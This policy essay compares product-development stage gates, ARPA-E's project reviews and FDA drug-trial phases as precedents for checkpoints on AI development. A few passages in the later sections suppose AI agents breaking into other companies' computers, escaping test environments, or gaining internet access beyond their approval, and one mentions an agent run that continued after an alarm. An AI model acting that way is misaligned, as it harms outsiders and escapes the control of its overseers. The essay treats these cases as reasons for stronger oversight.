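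Company records show how this can happen over the life of a project. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examined how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources through its gates. Early on, managers found it hard to prove a business case wrong because so little was certain. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the product and had less reason to update the case. When someone did revise a business case downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make managers less likely to end it. The study found the same patterns at a second company. Unlike the experiments, it covers real projects with money at stake, but two companies may not be typical.

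Teams also change their behavior to get through gates. In an August 2026 article for the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), Cooper and Xinjin Zhao, a former ExxonMobil executive, describe teams that treat passing a gate as winning. These teams spend time on elaborate slides and rehearsals that they could have spent testing the product or talking to customers. A respondent to the APQC survey said that teams set sales targets too high to win funding for their projects. Gatekeepers then have to judge a project on forecasts from the people who most want it to continue.

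Gates can also delay work. The Project Production Institute's *Stage Gate* argues that rigid gates make work pile up in large batches while projects wait for approval, which adds delay and cost. The argument is based on operations theory, not measurement. If it is right, reviewers would also have more work to judge at each gate.

Some firms do stop projects midway. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that these firms run more projects than others, allocate resources in steps, have dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. When several projects compete for the same money, managers can more easily see what a failing one costs them. People may therefore need support from the rest of the organisation before they are willing to stop a project at a gate.

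### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

Public research funders usually leave a project alone once they have paid for it. But staff at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research for the US government, can end a project early or change its budget or timeline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions in *Know when to fold 'em*.

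The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which draws on earlier work by the same two researchers, explains how the reviews work. Each team agrees on technical milestones with a program director before it starts. Every quarter, the team submits a report and meets the director, who rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover. ARPA-E was still giving quarterly ratings in 2024, when it told new teams that its view of their milestones would not always match their own (ARPA-E, 2024).

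Missing a milestone starts a discussion in which the director tries to find out why the team missed it. The director may then change the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If the team met a milestone too easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not separately record changes to a target or date.

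ARPA-E ended only 25 of the 440 projects in the analysis early, or about 6%. Of those 25, 22 had a red rating in their last quarter. But 39% of all projects had at least one red quarter, so most projects that got into serious trouble continued. After a red quarter, a project had a 66% chance of another red, a 29% chance of yellow and a 5% chance of green. If the chance of staying red were the same every quarter, a run of red ratings would last about three quarters on average (1 / 0.34).

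This could mean that program directors rescued difficult projects, or that they were slow to give up on them. Goldstein and Kearney found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, which suggests that the reviews identified trouble. Projects whose budget or timeline was cut also produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Goldstein and Kearney see this as evidence that active management can limit the risk of funding ambitious research. But the cuts may have disrupted the work, and short-term results may miss the value of a breakthrough that takes years. On average, ARPA-E's changes added a net $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its timeline.

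The agency's data can be used to check indirectly whether a new decision-maker helps. Program directors serve for about three years, so 70% of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies reported that these projects were no more likely than others to end early, after adjusting for the type of organisation, initial budget and planned length. This seems to contradict Boulding and colleagues' experiments, but the new directors did not necessarily arrive when a project was due for a decision. With only 25 early terminations, a modest effect would also be hard to detect.

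The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, another office in the US Department of Energy, funds large energy projects. It divided them into phases and used independent assessments at key points to reduce organisational bias, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. This arrangement is closer to the one that worked in the experiments, but a description of the framework cannot show whether it led to better decisions.

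The National Academies support ARPA-E's choice to rely on judgement rather than a fixed rule. If two red quarterly ratings in a row automatically ended a project, the agency might have to drop good research because its lead scientist was ill. In the experiments on escalation, however, predetermined rules reduced the bias that judgement allows. A funder could combine the two by automatically suspending a project after repeated red ratings until someone with no stake in it decides whether it should resume.

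### Conditional approval and live metrics

Cooper now thinks that gates need to change. In *Stage-Gate Agentic* (2025), he argued that AI agents are changing the speed and decision-making on which his original system relied. In a 2026 article, he and Zhao proposed that a project should continue unless there is a good reason to stop it.

Under this proposal, gatekeepers would give a conditional go and spend most of the meeting deciding which risks to test next. The team would then build a version of the product, test it with customers and in the laboratory, and adjust it. Cooper and Zhao want gates to help companies learn quickly rather than make perfect investment decisions. They point out that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, despite decades of work on better criteria. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure does not show how the rejected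 projects would have done, and a company that takes worthwhile risks should expect many failures.

Cooper and Zhao also see the main danger of their approach in Agile development, a method from software in which teams work in short cycles. Agile has a reputation as a "perpetual-go machine" because an approved project can move from one cycle to the next without anyone seriously reconsidering it, even when new information makes it look worse.

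Their answer is a "dynamic gate" that does not depend on the calendar. Gatekeepers would have a dashboard with five live measures:

- a recommendation to continue or stop
- whether the project is on time
- its estimated economic value
- its chance of success
- the value it adds for each extra dollar spent

If a dashboard tracked projects continuously, gatekeepers could call a review as soon as the measures looked bad, instead of waiting months for the next gate. But Cooper and Zhao found no existing dashboard that does this for product development, so nobody has shown that it solves the problem.

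Earlier evidence gives reasons to doubt the new proposal. In Sethi and Iqbal's survey, conditional approval did not offset the harm from strict criteria, although the proposal also changes the default decision and adds rapid testing. In Boulding and colleagues' experiments, better information did little to reduce executives' commitment to failing products. The same managers can keep finding reasons to wait unless a particular measurement requires a review.

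The measures may also be unreliable, because a product's economic value and chance of success are estimates that someone has to update. At Sony Ericsson, people became less willing to revise a business case just as better evidence became available. If the project team supplies the estimates, a live display may only show the team's optimistic estimates every day. Frequent checks can also produce false alarms, which clinical trials limit with statistical stopping rules.

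The proposal would be stronger if each conditional approval expired on a fixed date or after a fixed amount of spending. Work would then stop unless someone outside the project renewed the approval, and a bad enough reading could trigger that decision early. Teams could still move quickly between decisions, but a project could no longer continue just because everyone was too busy to reconsider it.

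Even then, the right default depends on how much harm a mistaken approval could do. Cooper and Zhao worry about cancelling promising products too early, which is reasonable when a failed prototype can go back for redesign. The five measures on their dashboard track time, money and commercial prospects, and all five could look healthy even if an AI agent had broken into another company's computers during an experiment.

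## What the phases of drug testing decide

Drug regulation is a closer comparison for AI safety than product development is, because its checkpoints exist mainly to protect people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheduled decision at two points, before a drug's first human trial and before the drug goes on sale. In between, the company usually tests the drug in three phases of human trials. The company decides after each phase whether to continue, but the FDA can stop the testing.

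### Before the first human trial

A company that wants to test a new drug in people sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. Federal rules, published online in the eCFR, require the company to include its animal and laboratory results, details of how it makes the drug, a plan for the trial and anything already known about the drug's effects in people. The application also names the people responsible for monitoring the trial and evaluating safety. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

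The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it does nothing, the company may start the trial. The phase change in an NIH grant works the opposite way, because no money arrives until staff act. The deadline prevents the FDA from delaying a trial by neglect, but it also means a trial can go ahead because a reviewer ran out of time.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, according to eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. Researchers study how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Keeping the trial small limits how many people the drug can harm. A drug that seriously harms one person in 20 would harm about four people in a trial of 80 and about 150 in a trial of 3,000.

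Karim Mikhail, who heads one of the FDA's drug centres, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies routinely submit too much data because they fear the FDA will block the trial. He also complained that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. But the FDA's 30-day review is about 4% of two years, so most of the delay must have other causes. Even in Australia, which HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* presents as fast for early trials, regulatory approval takes 21 to 28 days at best.

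The FDA is trying to save time on preparing the application instead. In a pilot programme, outside research institutions advise companies on the parts of an application (FDA, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) explains that the FDA could read this advice as each part is finished, but the 30-day clock would start only once it had the whole application. The FDA would keep sole authority over the decision.

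### From one phase to the next

Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in patients with the disease and looks for common short-term side effects, usually in no more than several hundred people. Before it starts, the company must send the FDA a detailed plan for the trial, called the protocol, and the ethics board must approve it. The company does not have to wait another 30 days, and the FDA does not have to reply.

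The same rule applies to phase 3, which usually involves several hundred to several thousand people. These trials gather the evidence needed to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. Before phase 3, a company can ask for an "end-of-phase 2" meeting, where FDA staff consider whether it is safe to proceed and whether the planned trials could support approval. The law does not require the meeting, and under the regulations, scheduling it should not delay the move to phase 3.

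Companies still have a good reason to attend the meeting. If they run the trials as agreed there, the FDA will presume that the design is good enough for an approval application, unless a significant scientific development changes that. The statute (GovInfo, 2020) also provides for written agreements on the design and size of trials. Once testing begins, the FDA can change such an agreement only if the company consents or a senior official identifies a substantial scientific issue. The meeting helps set criteria before the results exist, even though it cannot halt the work.

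The company makes the decision, so it can take a weak result forward. GlaxoSmithKline tested a lung cancer vaccine called MAGE-A3 in a phase 2 trial of 182 patients. Patients who received the vaccine did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company considered this promising enough for a phase 3 trial of 2,272 patients, which found no benefit. The case appears in FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017), a collection of products whose phase 2 and phase 3 results diverged.

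The three phases are partly a custom. Under the regulations, testing is "generally" divided this way, and phases may overlap. Companies sometimes combine phases 1 and 2 when a drug is too toxic for healthy volunteers, and seamless trials join phases under one protocol. But every trial, whatever the company calls it, needs a protocol that the FDA has received and an ethics board has approved.

A company must also get new ethics approval and notify the FDA before it makes certain changes to a trial, such as raising the dose above the planned level, adding significantly more people or dropping a safety test. It can report minor changes to a phase 1 trial once a year. If patients face an immediate hazard, it can change the protocol at once and notify the FDA and the ethics board afterwards.

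### The clinical hold

The FDA can delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way at any time by ordering a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that no new volunteers may then receive the drug. Patients already taking it are expected to stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The head of the FDA division reviewing the drug usually makes the decision and can give the order by telephone.

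The main grounds for the FDA to stop a phase 1 trial are an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading information about the drug, or too little information to judge the risk. Giving every volunteer the drug at the same time would be an unreasonable risk, for example, if the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot answer its question.

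A trial can normally go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond, but a trial on hold cannot resume until the FDA gives permission. The FDA is supposed to respond within 30 days after the company has answered every objection, but the trial stays on hold even if the FDA takes longer.

The FDA can order a hold only if it knows about a problem. When a company learns of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, it must report it within seven days. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it has 15 days from when it determines that the reaction must be reported. The FDA normally tries to resolve a problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. A company can stop its own trial sooner, sometimes on the advice of a data monitoring committee.

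The FDA can also terminate an IND, which ends all trials under it. In phases 2 and 3, one possible reason is convincing evidence that the drug does not work. A disappointing result falls well short of that standard, so the FDA leaves most decisions about unpromising drugs to the companies.

### The approval decision

At the last boundary, the default is refusal. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, bars companies from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, so the drug stays off the market if the FDA never decides.

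| Boundary | New evidence | Who can stop the work | If the FDA does nothing | People exposed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial | Animal and laboratory tests | Company, ethics board, FDA | Trial may start after 30 days | Usually 20 to 80 |
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | Side effects and how the body processes the drug | Company, ethics board, FDA | Trial may start once the FDA has the protocol and the ethics board approves | Up to several hundred |
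| Phase 2 to phase 3 | Early signs of benefit and common side effects | Company, ethics board, FDA | Same as for phase 2 | Several hundred to several thousand |
| Approval | Benefits and harms in larger trials | Company, FDA | Drug stays off the market | Anyone who receives a prescription |

The FDA is changing how much evidence it expects at this point. Its usual standard was two adequate and well-controlled trials, although since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) proposed making one trial the default. The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 moves in the same direction, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA can still refuse a drug, but the drug can reach that decision with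 less evidence.

### How often drugs pass

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, published in 2021 by the trade group BIO and its partners, covers more than 12,000 decisions or outcomes at the end of a phase, and counts a drug separately for each disease it might treat. An earlier academic study, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019), used data on more than 21,000 compounds.

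| Step | BIO, 2011–2020 | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% | 66.4% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% | 58.3% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 13.8% |

The BIO figure for phase 3 combines two steps. After phase 3, 57.8% of drugs went on to an application, and the FDA approved 90.6% of those applications. Multiplying the rates for the first three steps shows that about 9% of drugs reached an application. This agrees with the FDA's rough estimate that nine in ten drugs tested in humans are never submitted for approval.

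The estimates differ most for phase 2, partly because Wong and colleagues filled in gaps in the records. If a drug appeared in phase 3 with no recorded phase 2 trial, they inferred that it had passed phase 2, which raises their estimate. They also calculated the overall rate by following drugs along their whole path, so it is not the product of the three rates above it.

Many drugs in both datasets stop, but a low pass rate does not prove that a boundary works. Companies sometimes drop drugs because they run out of money, a competitor gets ahead or the market looks too small. They also have commercial reasons to abandon a drug that does not work, and might do so even if no regulator required it.

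A pass rate also cannot show whether the right drugs passed. Suppose that 30 of 100 drugs work and that 29 of the 100 go on to the next phase, a pass rate of 29%. If those 29 were chosen at random, about 9 of them (30%) would work. A good test with the same pass rate might choose 24 drugs that work (83%) and only 5 that don't.

For the same reason, the FDA's 90.6% approval rate does not show that its final review is lenient. Companies know roughly what evidence the FDA requires and have little reason to apply without it. The threat of refusal may have its greatest effect by deterring companies from submitting weak applications.

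A better test compares what happens to the same product with and without the gate. One of the FDA's 22 cases comes close. The CoStar stent, a tube that holds open an artery in the heart, won approval in the European Union after a small study suggested it worked as well as other stents, and doctors there used it widely. The FDA insisted on a large controlled trial first. In that trial of 1,700 patients, 11% of those with the CoStar stent had a major cardiac event within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with a rival stent. The company had not held the stent back in Europe, so an outside regulator's requirement did make a difference here. This is only one case, though, and medical devices don't go through the same phases as drugs.

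### What phase 3 catches

In each of the FDA's 22 cases, a drug, vaccine or device looked promising in phase 2 or a similar early study, but a later, larger trial contradicted the result. The larger trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven.

Torcetrapib, a heart drug made by Pfizer, shows how this happens. Phase 2 trials confirmed that it raised "good" HDL cholesterol and lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol, but sometimes also found small increases in blood pressure. Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million developing and testing the drug.

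The phase 3 trial tested whether torcetrapib prevented heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events. More than 15,000 people at high risk took a statin, a standard cholesterol medicine, with either torcetrapib or a placebo. Cholesterol levels improved again, but patients on torcetrapib were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die from any cause. The trial ended three years early.

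An ordinary phase 2 trial would have been too small to reveal the extra deaths. Suppose 1% of patients on the placebo would die during a trial, and a 58% increase makes that 1.58% on the drug. With 150 patients in each group, researchers would expect 1.5 deaths on the placebo and 2.4 on the drug, a difference that could easily be chance. With 7,500 in each group, they would expect 75 and about 119. Chance would typically shift that difference of 44 by about 14 deaths, so researchers could be fairly confident that the drug was dangerous.

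Phase 3 found the harm partly because of its size, but also because it measured more than cholesterol. If it had measured only cholesterol in 15,000 people, it would have confirmed the phase 2 result more precisely and missed the harm. An automated research loop has the same weakness if it repeats one test thousands of times.

Phase 3 can also reveal that the earlier evidence was wrong. Pfizer's cancer drug figitumumab entered phase 3 after more tumours seemed to shrink in patients who took it with chemotherapy. In one of the phase 3 trials, 5% of patients on the drug died from treatment-related causes, compared with 1% on chemotherapy alone. After the trials ended early, Pfizer retracted the article reporting the phase 2 data, because some patients had been counted as responding without confirmation that their tumours had shrunk. Whoever approved the move to phase 3 had relied on faulty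 data.

Sometimes a later phase finds a problem that people can manage. A long-acting injection of the schizophrenia drug olanzapine caused profound sedation or confusion after about 0.07% of injections. If 80 volunteers had each received one injection, there was about a 95% chance that none would have had this reaction. Phase 3 trials revealed the problem, and the FDA approved the drug on condition that health workers watch patients for three hours after each dose.

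The cases also give a reason to be cautious about relying on a single trial. Qutenza, a skin patch made from chilli extract, already had approval for nerve pain after shingles when its maker tested it for nerve pain caused by HIV. The first large trial found significant relief, but a second, similar trial did not, and the FDA refused approval for the new use. Prasad and Makary count data from a related condition as possible supporting evidence, so if the company had run only the first trial, it might have met a one-trial standard.

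These cases don't show how often phase 2 trials mislead, because the FDA chose them from a larger pool of similar examples to illustrate the problem. The agency also had an interest in the conclusion. BioPharma Dive noted that the FDA published the collection while several critics of its approval standards were rumoured candidates to lead the agency. The collection also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a company abandons a useful drug after a misleading phase 2 trial, because nobody then runs the phase 3 trial that would reveal it.

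### Whether AI could have similar boundaries

Drug trials are informative partly because each phase tests something different, as torcetrapib shows. The number of people exposed increases in steps, so an early mistake harms dozens rather than thousands. An outside body can also refuse permission to continue, which matters most when a company wants to go ahead on weak evidence.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell consider how well this approach would suit the most capable AI models. They define approval regulation as minimum testing requirements combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that simply copying it for AI would work badly, because of problems that threaten each of these conditions.

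One difficulty in applying these phases to AI is defining the product. A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same from phase 1 to phase 3, so each trial adds to what researchers know about it. Developers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and earlier tests may then be a poor guide to how it will behave.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms of AI. Drug researchers face surprises too, but they can count deaths and hospital admissions without knowing in advance how a drug might cause them. That is how the torcetrapib trial detected a danger that the cholesterol measurements had missed. AI developers have no equally broad measure of harm, so a sequence of tests could check for several different problems and still miss the one that matters.

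A phase 1 trial limits harm because only the volunteers take the drug, but an AI agent that escapes its test environment could affect people who never agreed to take part. Adding users gradually would not prevent this. Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI than for an IND, which has a single sponsor, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it.

These objections are strongest against a system that relies on one approval before public release. The FDA's first checkpoint may be a better precedent, because it comes before anyone takes the drug. An equivalent for AI would come before a model gained access to systems outside its test environment, even if only the developer's staff were using it. A legislature could give a regulator the power to refuse that access, but the regulator would still need good enough tests to know when to refuse. Carpenter and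 Ezell expect better evaluation methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to help with some of the problems they identify.

Speed would remain a problem. Thirty days is short compared with a drug trial that lasts for months, but at 12 experiments an hour, autoresearch could run 8,640 experiments in that time, too many for a regulator to review individually. The rules on changing a drug trial suggest letting the loop keep editing its code but requiring new approval before it gains internet access or control of other computers. Someone would still have to check that an apparently minor edit had not already given it either capability.

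## What happened when trial phases were merged

Drug companies have already tried removing the pauses between trial phases. A seamless trial joins two or more phases under one protocol, so a company can go from finding a dose to testing whether the drug works without opening a new study. Cancer researchers took up the approach in the 2010s, and regulators have since had to replace some of the oversight that the pauses provided.

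### How a seamless trial removes the pause

After an ordinary phase 1 trial, the company analyses the results, writes a protocol for phase 2, gets an ethics board's approval, signs contracts with hospitals and starts recruiting again. HHS estimates that ethics approval and contract negotiations can delay a US trial's first enrolment by up to 13 months. In a seamless trial, the hospitals are already taking part, so the company goes through most of these steps only once.

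A seamless cancer trial usually begins like any phase 1 trial, with small groups of patients receiving increasing doses. When a dose seems tolerable, researchers add larger groups called expansion cohorts, each for a particular cancer or dose. Each cohort serves as a small phase 2 trial, and if it goes well, the researchers can enlarge it or add another.

If the protocol doesn't already provide for a new cohort, the company has to amend it. The ethics board must approve the amendment, but the company doesn't have to wait for the FDA to reply. According to HHS, amendments still cause delay and uncertainty even when companies are free to proceed. The FDA therefore plans an online tracker that will show a company when staff have reviewed its amendment and decided no action is needed.

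Merging the phases removes the months between trials when no new patients receive the drug and the company has to compile its results and decide whether another study is worth starting. No legal veto is lost, because a separate phase 2 trial can also start without a reply from the FDA.

### How KEYNOTE-001 grew

The best-known seamless trial, KEYNOTE-001, tested pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that Merck sells as Keytruda. The drug blocks PD-1, a receptor that tumours can use to hold back the immune system. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that the trial, the drug's first in humans, began in 2011 to find a dose for phase 2. The first part tested doses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, given every two or three weeks, according to *Pembrolizumab*.

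Tumours shrank in many of the first patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, so Merck enlarged the melanoma group to measure how often this happened and to compare doses. Lung cancer patients also responded, and Merck added a group for them, then groups for other cancers. The trial eventually treated more than 1,200 people, 15 times the usual upper limit for phase 1.

The FDA approved pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma on September 4, 2014, less than four years after the study began. *Development of PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors as a form of cancer immunotherapy* reports that the approval relied on a cohort of 173 patients whose disease had progressed despite earlier treatment. Tumours shrank substantially in 26% of these patients.

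A rival drug gives a rough idea of the time saved. Nivolumab, which also blocks PD-1, took about eight years to go from its first human trials in 2006 to its first US approval in December 2014, after a separate phase 3 trial. The merged phases probably explain only part of pembrolizumab's faster approval. Merck could learn from the nivolumab trials, which had already shown that blocking PD-1 could shrink tumours. Pembrolizumab also had the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" status from 2013, which brings closer attention from the agency's staff.

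KEYNOTE-001 still went through the FDA's 30-day review, ethics reviews of its amendments, and the FDA's approval decision. Between the two FDA reviews, Merck decided for itself when the results justified adding another cohort.

The approval was also conditional. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, on condition that the company later confirms that patients are better off. Merck did so in a randomised trial in which patients on pembrolizumab lived longer than those on ipilimumab, an older drug. The FDA therefore still required the stronger test, but Merck completed it after the drug was on the market. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

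### Surveys of seamless trials

*Seamless Designs* (Hobbs, Barata and colleagues, 2019) surveyed early cancer trials presented at a major annual conference from 2010 to 2017. It counted as seamless only trials that were testing a drug in people for the first time and enrolled at least 100 patients. Only 51 of 1,786 trials (2.9%) qualified, but they averaged about 165 patients each and accounted for 14.6% of all the patients.

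About 49% of patients in the seamless trials had severe side effects from the treatment, and seven trials reported at least one death from it. These figures show that many people can be exposed to a drug before its maker has to justify a new study. The survey can't establish whether seamless trials are more dangerous than ordinary ones, because it did not compare similar patients taking the same drugs in separate phases, and cancer drugs often have severe side effects.

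Adding cohorts also increases the chance of a misleading result. The median seamless trial had three expansion cohorts, and one had 13. Suppose an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of looking promising in any one cohort. The chance that it looks promising in at least one is 14% with three cohorts (1 − 0.95³) and 49% with 13. A company that follows up the best result without accounting for the number of cohorts may be developing a drug that looked promising only by chance.

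Manji and colleagues (2013) reviewed 611 phase 1 cancer trials, of which 149 enrolled extra patients in an expansion cohort. About a quarter of those 149 did not report the cohort's purpose. Among trials that used the extra patients to check safety, roughly half found new side effects and 13% changed the recommended dose. Researchers had already chosen a dose for the expansion, but the early groups were often too small to settle it.

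### The safeguards that FDA authors proposed

By 2016, the FDA was overseeing more than 40 large first-in-human cancer programmes of this kind. In *Seamless Oncology-Drug Development*, three of its officials, Prowell, Theoret and Pazdur (2016), wrote that the approach could bring effective drugs to patients sooner, but warned that a trial could grow faster than its safety oversight. They wanted companies to plan each expansion in advance, justify its size and have independent oversight.

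The FDA developed these ideas in guidance that it completed in 2022. It recommends that companies:

- use large first-in-human trials only for serious diseases that existing treatments cannot cure
- give a scientific reason for each cohort and a statistical justification for its size
- specify when too few responses or too many side effects would end a cohort
- appoint an independent committee to review safety and recommend changes
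- quickly send important safety findings to every investigator, the ethics boards and the FDA
- update the consent form as they learn more about the risks

The recommendations restore the criteria and independent judgement that a phase boundary can provide, but not the pause of the whole trial. One cohort can stop while the others continue. That is sensible if the problem affects only one type of cancer, but less so if the drug harms the liver in everyone who takes it, so the committee needs to see the data from all the cohorts together.

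The safeguards also cannot make up for a missing comparison group. Epacadostat, a drug meant to strengthen pembrolizumab's effect, looked promising in a combined phase 1 and 2 trial. Tumours shrank in 12 of the first 22 melanoma patients who took both drugs, but the trial had no group taking pembrolizumab alone. In a phase 3 trial of 706 patients, tumours shrank in 34% of those who took both drugs and 32% of those who took pembrolizumab with a placebo, and the combination did not delay the disease's progression. A small randomised phase 2 trial might have revealed the problem more cheaply, although companies that keep their phases separate can skip that step too.

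### Weak evidence on dosing

The usual way to choose the dose of a cancer drug dates from chemotherapy. Because a larger dose was likely to kill more of the tumour, researchers raised it until the side effects became intolerable. They often treated three patients at a time and counted severe side effects over the first few weeks. If a dose severely harms 20% of patients, the chance that all three escape severe harm is 51% (0.8³), so a harmful dose can easily pass.

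This method suits many newer drugs poorly. A drug that blocks one protein may reach its full effect well below the highest tolerable dose, and raising the dose further adds only side effects. Patients may take the drug for months or years, so persistent diarrhoea that seemed bearable for three weeks can make them stop treatment.

Companies chose doses this way before seamless trials existed, so merging the phases did not create the problem. But the pause before phase 2 gave them an opportunity to compare doses. In a seamless trial, researchers can give every new cohort the first dose that seemed tolerable, and the evidence for approval then comes from patients on that dose.

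Amgen tested sotorasib, its drug for lung cancers with a particular mutation in the KRAS gene, in a combined phase 1 and 2 trial at daily doses from 180 to 960 milligrams. None caused side effects severe enough to stop the increases, so researchers took the highest dose forward. The FDA granted accelerated approval in May 2021, after tumours shrank substantially in 36% of 124 patients. However, much lower doses had produced similar levels of the drug in the blood, so the agency required Amgen to compare 960 milligrams with 240.

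Amgen compared the two doses in 209 patients. Tumours shrank in about 33% of those on the high dose and 25% of those on the low dose. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +20 percentage points, so the high dose might be considerably better on this measure or no better. The median time before the disease worsened was 5.4 months on the high dose and 5.6 months on the low dose, and diarrhoea was more common on the high dose. In December 2023, when doctors had been prescribing the 960-milligram dose for two and a half years, the FDA accepted that Amgen had met the requirement, and the dose stayed the same.

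The FDA had started Project Optimus in 2021 to move this work earlier. It asks companies to choose a dose using evidence on benefit, side effects and blood levels, instead of taking the highest dose patients can tolerate. Guidance the agency finalised in 2024 recommends a randomised comparison of at least two doses before the main trial. The comparison does not have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better.

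KEYNOTE-001 shows that a company can compare doses without separating the phases again. Merck randomly assigned 173 melanoma patients to 2 or 10 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks. Tumours shrank in 26% of patients on each dose, and Merck brought the lower one to market. Each group had fewer than 90 patients, so the true rates could still have differed by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The drug caused severe side effects in 15% of patients on the low dose and 8% on the high dose, a surprising result that could be due to chance. Even so, the comparison spared patients a dose five times as high that had no visible advantage.

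### A death in Rennes

Companies also merge the early parts of trials in healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from the drug. In 2015, the Portuguese company Bial hired the research firm Biotrial to test BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France. The drug blocked an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it would treat pain and other conditions. One protocol covered single doses, the effect of food, repeated doses and, finally, how the drug acted in the body. The French medicines agency and an ethics committee approved the whole sequence that summer.

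Biotrial gave single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. It then gave successive groups of volunteers daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams for ten days. In each group, six people took the drug and two took a placebo. The protocol required a safety review before each increase. No serious harm was reported, and the next group started on 50 milligrams on January 6, 2016.

On the evening of January 10, after his fifth dose, one volunteer went to hospital with neurological symptoms. Doctors at first suspected a stroke. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five volunteers on the drug their sixth dose. The man's condition worsened, and Biotrial stopped the trial later that day. He died on January 17. The other five also went to hospital, and four of them had neurological symptoms.

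Stopping after the first admission might not have prevented these injuries. The five volunteers had each taken 250 milligrams by then, as much as the man who died. Volunteers in the previous group had taken 200 milligrams over ten days without serious harm. But nobody knew on that Monday morning whether another dose would make things worse.

The French government's social affairs inspectorate found that the medicines agency had followed the rules in approving the trial, but blamed Biotrial for three major failings. The firm had not found out enough about the man's condition before dosing the others. It had not told them what had happened, so they could not decide whether to continue. It also did not tell the agency until January 14, three days after stopping the trial. Biotrial disputed the criticism.

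An expert committee appointed by the medicines agency also criticised the design. The daily dose had doubled at each earlier step but then increased 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 milligrams, although much lower doses already appeared to block the enzyme fully. The trial had checkpoints between doses, but they did not prevent this unnecessary increase. When the first volunteer fell ill, nothing automatically stopped the next dose. OpenAI's incident showed the same weakness, as the agent's run continued for hours after the alarm.

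### The European guideline of 2017

The European Medicines Agency already had a guideline on first-in-human trials, which it issued in 2007 after an antibody called TGN1412 made six volunteers in London critically ill within hours. In July 2017 the agency adopted a revision that directly addresses protocols combining several parts.

Before each higher dose and each new part of the trial, the people responsible are expected to review the data from earlier groups, including side effects, blood levels and signs of the drug's action. The protocol should state in advance which data they need and who makes the decision. It should also set a maximum dose and explain why a dose that high might be needed. A company that wants to go outside the approved limits has to return to the regulator.

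The guideline also recommends treating one volunteer before the rest of a group. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if the drug may have caused a serious reaction in one person, meaning an event such as death or admission to hospital. It should also stop if two people in the same group have severe reactions that don't meet that definition of serious. The protocol must specify whether the trial then ends or is suspended until someone has assessed the case.

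Under this rule, the admission on January 10 should have halted dosing, unless the doctors had ruled out the drug as a cause. That exception matters because doctors first suspected a stroke, which can have other causes. A stricter rule would stop dosing after any unexplained hospital admission and restart it once someone had shown that the drug was an unlikely cause. This would sometimes interrupt a trial unnecessarily, but in healthy volunteers a delay of a day or two does little harm.

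### The FDA's real-time trials

Seamless trials removed much of the wait before the next study. The FDA now wants to shorten its own wait for data. On April 28, 2026, it announced two real-time clinical trials, in which it receives agreed safety and outcome signals as they occur. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the ultimate goal is continuous trials across all phases of drug development.

AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial, TRAVERSE, is treating patients with previously untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. MD Anderson Cancer Center and the University of Pennsylvania are taking part. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer, and the company was still choosing its final sites at the time of the announcement. By then, the FDA had agreed with each company on criteria for reporting signals, and had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial through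 the technology company Paradigm Health.

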